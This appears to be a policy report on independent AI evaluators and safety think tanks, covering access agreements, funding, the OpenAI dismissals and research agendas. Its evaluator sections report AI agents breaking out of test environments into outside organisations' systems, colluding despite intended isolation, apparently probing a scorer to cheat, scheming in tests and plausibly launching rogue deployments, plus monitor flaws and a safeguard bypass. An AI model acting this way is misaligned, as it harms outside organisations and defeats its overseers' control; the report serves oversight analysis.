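METR is best known for its time horizons. AI models quickly reach the top score on any fixed test, and scores on different tests aren't comparable, so long-term trends are hard to measure. To get around this, METR ranked tasks by how long they take a human expert. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the researchers combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 small software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest includes research problems on which most experts can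 make progress in eight hours.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may finish much faster. METR's *Why donate?* reports the main result: time horizons doubled about every seven months for six years. METR later looked at nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of improvement.

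The method has since reached its limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. New tasks that extended the range to 32 hours would cover only one more doubling, about three months at the recent rate. METR would need to know how long an expert takes on each new task, which could mean paying someone for most of a working week. AISI had a similar problem when two models completed its hardest cyber test.

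Time horizons are also easy to misread. According to Second Thoughts, many readers took the original study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years, which the study doesn't show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings in which testers ran the model. A time horizon is therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether one model is safe to release.

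Other private evaluators specialise in particular dangers. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. In December 2024 it published tests of six frontier models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, according to its *Scheming research*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test of how well models can solve problems in virology laboratories. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists this test among the three most common public tests of biological risk. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities.

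In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the version it planned to launch.

### Checking a developer's own case

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low enough to accept. METR has reviewed these reports, or sections of them, five times since October 2025, according to its *Updates*. For the first review, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions, then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

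Later reviews worked similarly. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed the revised version that Anthropic sent it in March, and published both reviews. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

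This kind of review takes fairly few resources and lets an outsider check whether the redactions hide anything important. But the reviewer starts from the developer's argument and mostly sees evidence the developer has selected. A company could probably mislead METR by leaving out an unfavourable document that METR didn't know to ask for.

METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The study covers models in internal use, so it partly fills the gap that AISI identified in its letter to Burnham. It also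 shows that several rival companies will sometimes give the same private body access to their models.

METR has also tested how developers monitor their own agents. One of its staff spent three weeks on this at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood spent another three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers who did the OpenAI tests found several new vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for the company. The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in production, but they had not checked this.

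### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of the agents' cyber skills. OpenAI then brought in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

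The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

The researchers were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. Their first two drafts raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They started with about 285 records of what individual agents did and thought, and ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, and they had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

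The outside evaluators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated during the test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how an automated scorer marked their work. OpenAI was preparing its own report, so the public would have heard something anyway, but outsiders had now read the agents' reasoning themselves.

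METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits paid for agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis because three people couldn't read over a thousand very long records in six days. METR warned that these agents made mistakes, and that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because the same model had taken part in the incident. A public investigator would face the same volume of material, but could insist on checking the results with another company's model.

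OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also gave broader comments on the draft, and METR made some changes to the report's emphasis and tone.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. Like the silent evaluator in the earlier example, METR could lose future access, even though no fee was at stake. Its openness makes the report more credible, but readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

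The agreement also left out some of the most important questions. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The day before the agreement was signed, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

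### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after this and similar incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, according to the French technology site Clubic. Evaluators at the lowest level make targeted inquiries with whatever access Anthropic gives them, and need its consent to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish freely, subject to limited redactions. The highest level adds access close to an employee's, and so far only METR has it. Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

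OpenAI's agreements instead give each evaluator a particular subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and the table compares OpenAI's arrangements with Anthropic's. "Unclear" marks terms that neither side has specified in its main public statements.

| Evaluator | Access | Payment by developer | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
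| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged discussions or model architecture | None, but free use of models | Yes, with no veto | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can say publicly that cuts are excessive |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | What Anthropic provides for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in its August risk report | Unclear | Only with Anthropic's consent | Covered by the need for consent |
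| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of safeguards and model behaviour; exact access unclear | Anthropic pays for the first phase | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and approved employees | Unclear | Yes, two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Yes, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |
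| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None, but free use of models | Yes | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Unclear | Yes | Confidential information |

METR's agreement with Anthropic lists what METR's staff can't see and lets them ask about nearly everything else, whereas Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lists what Apollo's staff can see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The difference matters most when evaluators find something unexpected, because METR can follow it up while Apollo may have to negotiate.

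Broad access is useful only if evaluators have enough staff time to use it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so six people at one developer is more than a tenth of the organisation. It could not place that many at every frontier developer without giving up much of its other work.

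Confidentiality also has a drawback. Companies worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals, so METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a small group inside METR. These restrictions probably make developers more willing to share information, but they also make it harder for METR to notice that two companies have the same problem, which is one of the main advantages of an evaluator that works with several companies.

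### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised evaluators. He welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and thinks the company chose credible partners with valuable questions to investigate. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. This looks to him like a retreat, though he hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards the original promise.

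Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) give details that support him. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

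OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Both points are reasonable for a pilot, but "employee-like access" is still the wrong description, since an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's approval to talk to each colleague. Anthropic's agreement with METR a month earlier shows that a frontier developer can offer much more access.

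Still, some of OpenAI's terms protect evaluators quite well. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Refusing therefore has a downside for OpenAI, even when the evidence stays secret. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

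### Who pays

Donors have given private evaluators far more money as interest in their work has grown. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay the commitments over several years. Even so, $71 million is about seven times what Congress gives the US federal centre in a year.

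METR doesn't accept money from AI companies. According to METR's description of its funding, its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. So it is a private body that receives some public money, much like the research groups that AISI supports with grants.

METR has tightened its rule on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

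It does accept free use of their models, as does AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but takes credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Credits are less worrying than cash because they don't pay anyone's salary. But an evaluator that had to buy the credits it uses for research would need a much larger budget, and no donor can replace access to an unreleased model.

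Clubic reports that some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't really independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Rules about money can't resolve this objection. Shared beliefs might make METR too trusting of a company that seems to share its concerns, but they could also make METR harder to satisfy. The best check would be to have evaluators with different backgrounds examine the same developer.

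Commercial evaluators have more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic is paying directly for the first phase of Accenture's work, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could therefore endanger that partnership as well as the evaluation fee. Goodfire has close ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down.

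In an open letter on this problem, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture's appointment looks hard to defend by that standard. The signatories have an interest in such a rule, which would exclude some large competitors, but their argument fits the earlier evidence on bond ratings.

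A strict rule would also leave fewer evaluators in a field that is already short of them. Accenture can hire and train many more people than METR can, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A government could use such a firm for routine testing but exclude it from judging its own large clients.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool would resemble the central fund in Gujarat and would prevent any single developer from punishing an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But if developers jointly controlled the fund, they could still prefer evaluators who were easy on all of them.

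### Accidents during tests

Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had reached the open internet from cyber test environments meant to be sealed off, and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR is investigating these incidents too. Poor test design also contributed to the Hugging Face case, where the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those given tasks that faults in the test had made impossible.

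Any developer, contractor or government institute that runs dangerous tests needs to check the environment first. Bringing in a contractor adds a risk, because each side may assume the other has confirmed that the environment is sealed. The contract should specify who checks this, who watches the test while it runs and who can stop it.

Evaluators are also targets. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, and METR has to protect these secrets with a much smaller staff than any of the developers has.

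### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators in the Hugging Face case.

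OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee who talks frankly to an evaluator could easily share something company policy forbids. No independent party has published findings on what the three employees did, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being helpful.

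Either way, the dismissals could make evaluation harder. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Von Arx pointed out that evaluators rely on employees to tell them what they have missed. Evaluators can negotiate access to documents and models, but they can't protect a source from losing their job. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee, which is unlikely to reassure those who are already nervous.

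### Powers that private bodies lack

Private evaluators can't force a developer to give them access. A member of SecureBio wrote in a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that, without a government mandate, it was up to each company to arrange tests before release. Access has improved a great deal since then, but companies still decide whether to grant it. METR and Redwood, for example, agreed not to investigate whether the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI was part of a wider pattern. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A state that sues can ask a court to order a company to hand over evidence.

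A private evaluator also has no right to hold classified information. A government can give the evaluator's staff security clearances and let them work in a secure facility, but it can also withdraw that access. METR's confidentiality rules may satisfy a company, but they don't entitle METR to see intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. A private evaluator may therefore test a model's capabilities very well and still know little about which results matter most for national security.

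Finally, nobody has to act on a private evaluator's findings. The same is true of a government institute's findings unless a law says otherwise. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI had found a way around its safeguards in six hours but had then been unable to test the final version properly. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it was free to release the model. A legislature could give a public institute the power to delay a release, but a private evaluator can only publish what it knows, refuse to take part, or try to persuade people who do have power. METR's president, Chris Painter, tried persuasion in September, when he gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident.

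## Safety think tanks and the problems they study

Safety think tanks have even less power than private evaluators. They rarely get special access to models, and no official has to read what they publish. Their value to a government therefore depends largely on whether they study questions that officials need answered. One argument for doing research inside the state is that think tanks instead study whatever interests their donors and researchers.

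A claim that research is useful to government is hard to test, because almost any research might help some official eventually. It is easier to check whether the research addresses items on a list of what public bodies say they need to know.

### What public bodies want to know

British departments publish lists of this kind under the name Areas of Research Interest (ARIs). According to the Government Office for Science's *Areas of research interest*, they go back to Paul Nurse's 2015 review of the research councils, in which he wanted a statement of research needs covering every department. Departments have published ARIs since 2017, and the public can search them in a database. In its guidance, *Writing and using Areas of Research Interest*, the office asks departments to highlight evidence gaps they need to fill.

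The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Britain's benefits system and serves more than 23 million people. In the list that DWP (2026) published in June, it asked researchers about AI's effects on the labour market and about several problems with its own use of AI:

- how to use AI to reduce fraud and error
- what benefits and risks AI brings to its services
- how to get data reliable enough for automation, given its legal duties
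- how to remove the barriers that stop customers and staff trusting AI
- how to measure the impact of a technology that changes so fast

AISI's parent ministry, DSIT, has a broader list of AI questions, grouped under six headings that include jobs, productivity, public services and risk (DSIT, 2024). A safety think tank might ask some of these questions, such as which risks are most urgent and whether AI companies have enough incentive to measure and reduce them. Others are about the government's own work, such as how to make sure public bodies adopt AI safely and whether it will save them money in the long run. AI is not one of the seven themes in HM Treasury's *HMT Areas of Research Interest* (2024), though it could easily come up under growth or public services.

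Government documents also describe the problems departments face. The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which the British government published in 2020, warned that public bodies may struggle to choose the right way to buy AI, deal with suppliers and write suitable contract terms. In the United States, the AI Action Plan gave the Department of Labor the job of improving the measurement of AI's effects on workers, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

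ARIs are an imperfect guide to which problems need study. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, notes that they usually cover medium- to long-term needs and that departments have no deadline for updating them. DSIT wrote its AI questions more than two years before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and its closest question to that problem was how to tell whether AI had caused a particular harm. Neither DSIT nor DWP asked how well AI systems work in Welsh, although DWP serves people in Wales. A think tank could usefully study this even though no department has requested it.

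### How well the agendas match

GovAI's work matches DSIT's list fairly well. For example, its researchers estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of tasks at an American company, or 47% if companies partly built the models into the software their staff use.

GovAI also describes a study by Luca Righetti that is relevant to DSIT's question about how to assess risks. Developers test what their models know about biology, but ministers can't work out from a test score how many people might die. Righetti used past cases, experts' estimates and forecasts to connect test scores to deaths. He considered a scenario in which AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from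 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reached similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. The result also depends on the assumed 10-point rise, which someone else would have to establish. Even so, expected deaths are much easier for a minister to compare with other dangers than a virology test score is.

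GovAI lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025. Many deal with regulation, AI agents or the practices of frontier developers. Judging by the titles, none is about how a ministry or public service should use AI.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published Araujo and colleagues' description of the first government institutes. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) highlighted work on AI agents, cybersecurity and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Its questions for 2026 included how to divide oversight between federal, state and private bodies, and how to govern AI in critical infrastructure. Officials have to decide both, though again these questions mostly concern regulators and security agencies.

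The Ada Lovelace Institute is much closer to the departments that run public services. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)*, one of the institute's four objectives for 2025–28 is to gather evidence on AI where it most affects people, with a focus on the public sector. The institute's *Buying AI* (2024) drew on earlier research in the NHS, local government and education. It describes procurement as an important chance to scrutinise a system and anticipate its risks, and cites prominent cases where public bodies struggled with technology they had bought.

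The table is an illustration based on these few agendas and publications, and a fuller search would probably turn up more matches.

| What public bodies need to know | Related think-tank work | Match |
|---|---|---|
| How AI will affect jobs (DSIT, DWP) | GovAI's estimates of the tasks AI could affect | Close |
| How to measure AI's effects on workers (US Department of Labor) | GovAI's proposals for the department's research hub | Close |
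| How to assess the risks of AI (DSIT) | GovAI's model of biological risk | Close |
| How to buy AI for public services (Office for AI) | Ada Lovelace Institute's work on procurement | Close |
| How to protect critical infrastructure (British government) | GovAI's planned study of attacks on the electrical grid; IAPS's question about governance | Partial |
| How to reduce benefit fraud and error with AI (DWP) | Nothing in GovAI's 2025 list | Poor |
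| How to get data reliable enough for AI (DWP) | Nothing in GovAI's 2025 list | Poor |

The claim that safety think tanks have detached agendas is too broad. A regulator or security official could use a lot of GovAI's work, but an official trying to reduce benefit fraud could use very little. A government that relied only on think tanks interested in frontier models would get good advice about those models but not much about its own services.

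Some of the poor matches probably aren't the think tanks' fault. Judging whether DWP's data is reliable enough for automation requires access to the data, which DWP would have to grant.

### What experts think researchers should study

Expert surveys are another way to judge a research agenda, but the results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and which answers respondents can choose from.

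In *Expert Survey*, a study led by IAPS, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank areas of technical AI research by how much good extra money would do. They divided the field into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating measured how strongly experts agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

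Forecasting which new abilities appear as models get bigger scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second (20.22), followed by tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19) and monitoring AI agents (19.70). Theoretical work on how machine learning works scored poorly.

The exact order of the areas means little. Only 53 of the 515 people the researchers invited rated anything, and just three rated the importance of the top area. If one of those three had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have scored about 19.8 and come third. The general preference for testing and monitoring is more believable because it shows up across many areas.

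Public bodies had almost no say in this ranking. Of the 43 people who answered questions about themselves, one worked mainly for a government, and 7% gave public policy or governance as their main expertise. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited researchers whose papers they had used to define the research areas. They deliberately left out governance and the social effects of AI, so respondents couldn't rate them. A benefits system that wrongly rejected thousands of claims could also easily fall below the survey's threshold for severe harm. These limits are reasonable for a guide to technical research, but a ministry shouldn't use the ranking as a general list of priorities.

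The survey is more useful for finding work that small grants can't support. Experts gave security measures that control access to models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, apparently because $10 million over two years isn't enough. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly concludes that the most important work tends to need governments or other large institutions. Irregular is a security company with an interest in the subject, but that the two studies agree is a decent reason for governments to pay for this work instead of waiting for donors.

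In a larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, including social harms as well as dangerous models. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The five risks the panel rated most severe were concentration of power, false information, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks.

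Here too, the ranking is less clear than it looks. The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Just 26.8% of all the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, the leading choice, among the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that measure but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues also asked what would happen if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts still thought each of five risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Testing models before release can do little about the last three. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm that is harder to measure, and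 the percentages are averages of personal judgements, so I am wary of treating them as forecasts.

The experts thought that general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, including governments, were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and that users and the public were most exposed to them. This supports public funding for research on social harms, because the people exposed to those harms can rarely commission studies. The finding doesn't show which of its own questions DWP should answer first.

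### How an agenda drifts

The money for this research often comes from the same few donors. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch AI and Redwood Research, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Redwood. These examples don't show each donor's share of the field's funding, and GovAI's annual report doesn't break down its funding by donor. But if two or three large donors lost interest in a subject, several organisations might have to drop it at once.

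Donors influence research openly by announcing what they want to fund. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, and wanted to spend $40 million across them. It had earlier granted $25 million for tests of how well AI agents do realistic tasks. Researchers who need money will naturally propose projects that fit. Donors therefore affect which questions get studied, but this isn't evidence that they have changed anyone's findings.

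A donor can also steer research towards public-sector problems. The Nuffield Foundation, which set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, also paid for the workshops behind the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Just outcomes* (2025). The workshops aimed to find gaps in AI research based on what policymakers need, in fields such as public health and administrative justice. Whether privately funded research addresses such needs therefore depends a great deal on the donor's own interests.

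Career incentives can have the same effect as money. Researchers earn more recognition for a new idea about AI agents than for checking whether a department's records are accurate. O'Brien and colleagues warn that newcomers and funders may follow the most visible laboratories and fashionable approaches, leaving fewer people and less money for useful work that gets little publicity. GovAI's three-month fellows choose their own projects under supervision. That is good training, but in Aghion and colleagues' model, researchers with this freedom will sometimes choose work that doesn't help with the practical problem.

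Many of these researchers also know the same people. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, and about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. A young researcher who hopes for such a job has good reason to study what people already in the field find important, and an expert on benefit appeals may never apply for a fellowship.

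Finally, often nobody in government is waiting for the answer. DWP tells researchers that its list of research questions is not an invitation to tender and that it can't respond to speculative requests for funding, though it can provide letters of support. A think tank that wants to study benefit fraud must therefore persuade a donor to pay for the work, and DWP can ignore the result. Departments create some of this detachment themselves by publishing questions without funding the research to answer them.

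Developers, by contrast, do ask for advice. In 2025, GovAI focused partly on helping frontier companies design and carry out their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks they consider unacceptable and how they will avoid them. Better frameworks could benefit everyone, but a think tank whose most attentive readers work for developers may gradually come to study the questions that matter to developers, even if no developer pays it.

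### Think-tank staff in government

Lending staff to government is one way to keep researchers in touch with what officials need. GovAI has placed researchers at DSIT and at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, where two worked on strategic foresight. Others who trained at GovAI now work at AISI and in the US Senate. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, once worked on loan in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

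Think-tank staff have also helped to write rules. As a vice-chair, Anderljung helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on the same code, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

These placements give officials knowledge they may lack, and researchers learn which decisions are coming up. They also give a think tank's views an advantage over those of groups that can't spare staff. A charity that helps people with benefit claims may know more about a failing public service than GovAI does, but it is less likely to have someone free to spend a year in a ministry. Who pays the person on placement also matters, as with Rob Reich's loan from Stanford to the American institute.

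GovAI's roles could also conflict. It advises frontier developers on their safety frameworks, one of its directors helped to write the European code for those developers, and it plans more research on how they can comply with laws in California, New York and the EU. This overlap may simply reflect how few people understand the subject, and someone who has seen how companies work can write more practical rules. Governments should still ask outside experts to declare their work for developers, including unpaid work.

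### Research that nobody asked for

The best argument for letting private organisations set their own research agendas is that public bodies often don't know what they will need. GovAI was founded ten years ago on what its director calls a speculative premise, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. At the time, the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. A government department looking for help with its current decisions would have had little reason to pay for GovAI's work, but several governments now want the expertise it produced.

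Testing for dangerous capabilities developed in a similar way. METR's evaluations go back to March 2023, eight months before Britain and the United States announced their institutes. If METR and others had waited for a ministry to publish a question about such tests, the new institutes would have had fewer methods to build on and fewer experienced people to hire.

Redwood Research, another example, developed "AI control", which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to escape their operators' control. O'Brien and colleagues report that private donors paid for this work, and that Google DeepMind and staff at AISI later endorsed the approach. The state could therefore benefit from early research it had not commissioned.

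Waiting for a government department to request research can also take too long. GovAI helped survey experts on when language models would reach certain levels of biological capability. Models had already passed thresholds that the experts expected them to reach only after 2030. A department that relied on the same expectations would have requested the research years late.

These successes are easy to remember because governments took them up. Few people write about the speculative projects that led nowhere, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often such research succeeds. They justify letting some researchers follow their own judgement, but a ministry still needs other people to work on the problems it already has.

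Independent groups can also study questions that ministers would rather avoid. A minister who has announced savings from AI, for example, has little reason to commission research that questions them. The Ada Lovelace Institute has questioned the government's claims about how much AI will improve productivity in public services. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports the institute's argument that these claims often leave out the quality of services, the wellbeing of workers and the cost of introducing AI. The estimates already affect spending and staffing, so the research bears directly on public-sector decisions.

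DWP's use of algorithms against fraud has attracted similar scrutiny. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained that the department had "rarely been proactive" in publishing information about its use of machine learning, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. One tool, which looks for fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had returned at most about £1.6 million a year. DWP said that the model was three times better at identifying the risk of fraud and that people always made the final decision, but it did not say whether the returns exceeded the tool's cost. That leaves outsiders poorly placed to help with the department's own question about using AI against fraud.

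### Public institutes miss problems too

Moving research into government doesn't guarantee that it will meet the needs of public services. DSIT's own list includes the question of how to reduce bias, but AISI concentrates on frontier models and security, and could do excellent work for years without answering it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, also had to change direction. *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (Horton, 2025) reports that it launched a programme on defence, the environment and health in October 2025. Its national status and public funding had evidently not settled which national problems it should work on.

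Public institutes also cannot answer every question about what AI is for. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues in its *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) that Britain lacks a clear, democratic vision of what technology in the public interest means. Scientists at AISI can test whether a model is dangerous, but they have no special authority to decide whether a council should use it to assess a family's needs. Researchers can help by finding out what the people affected want, but elected politicians then have to make the decision.

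A government department that needs a question answered can pay for the research. DCMS, the British ministry for culture, media and sport, is planning research on what helps businesses in its sectors adopt AI. It prefers randomised trials because it wants direct evidence of what works, not just what businesses report in interviews and surveys. Bidders can suggest other methods, but the department has set the question and is funding the work, so researchers have little room to pursue a separate agenda.

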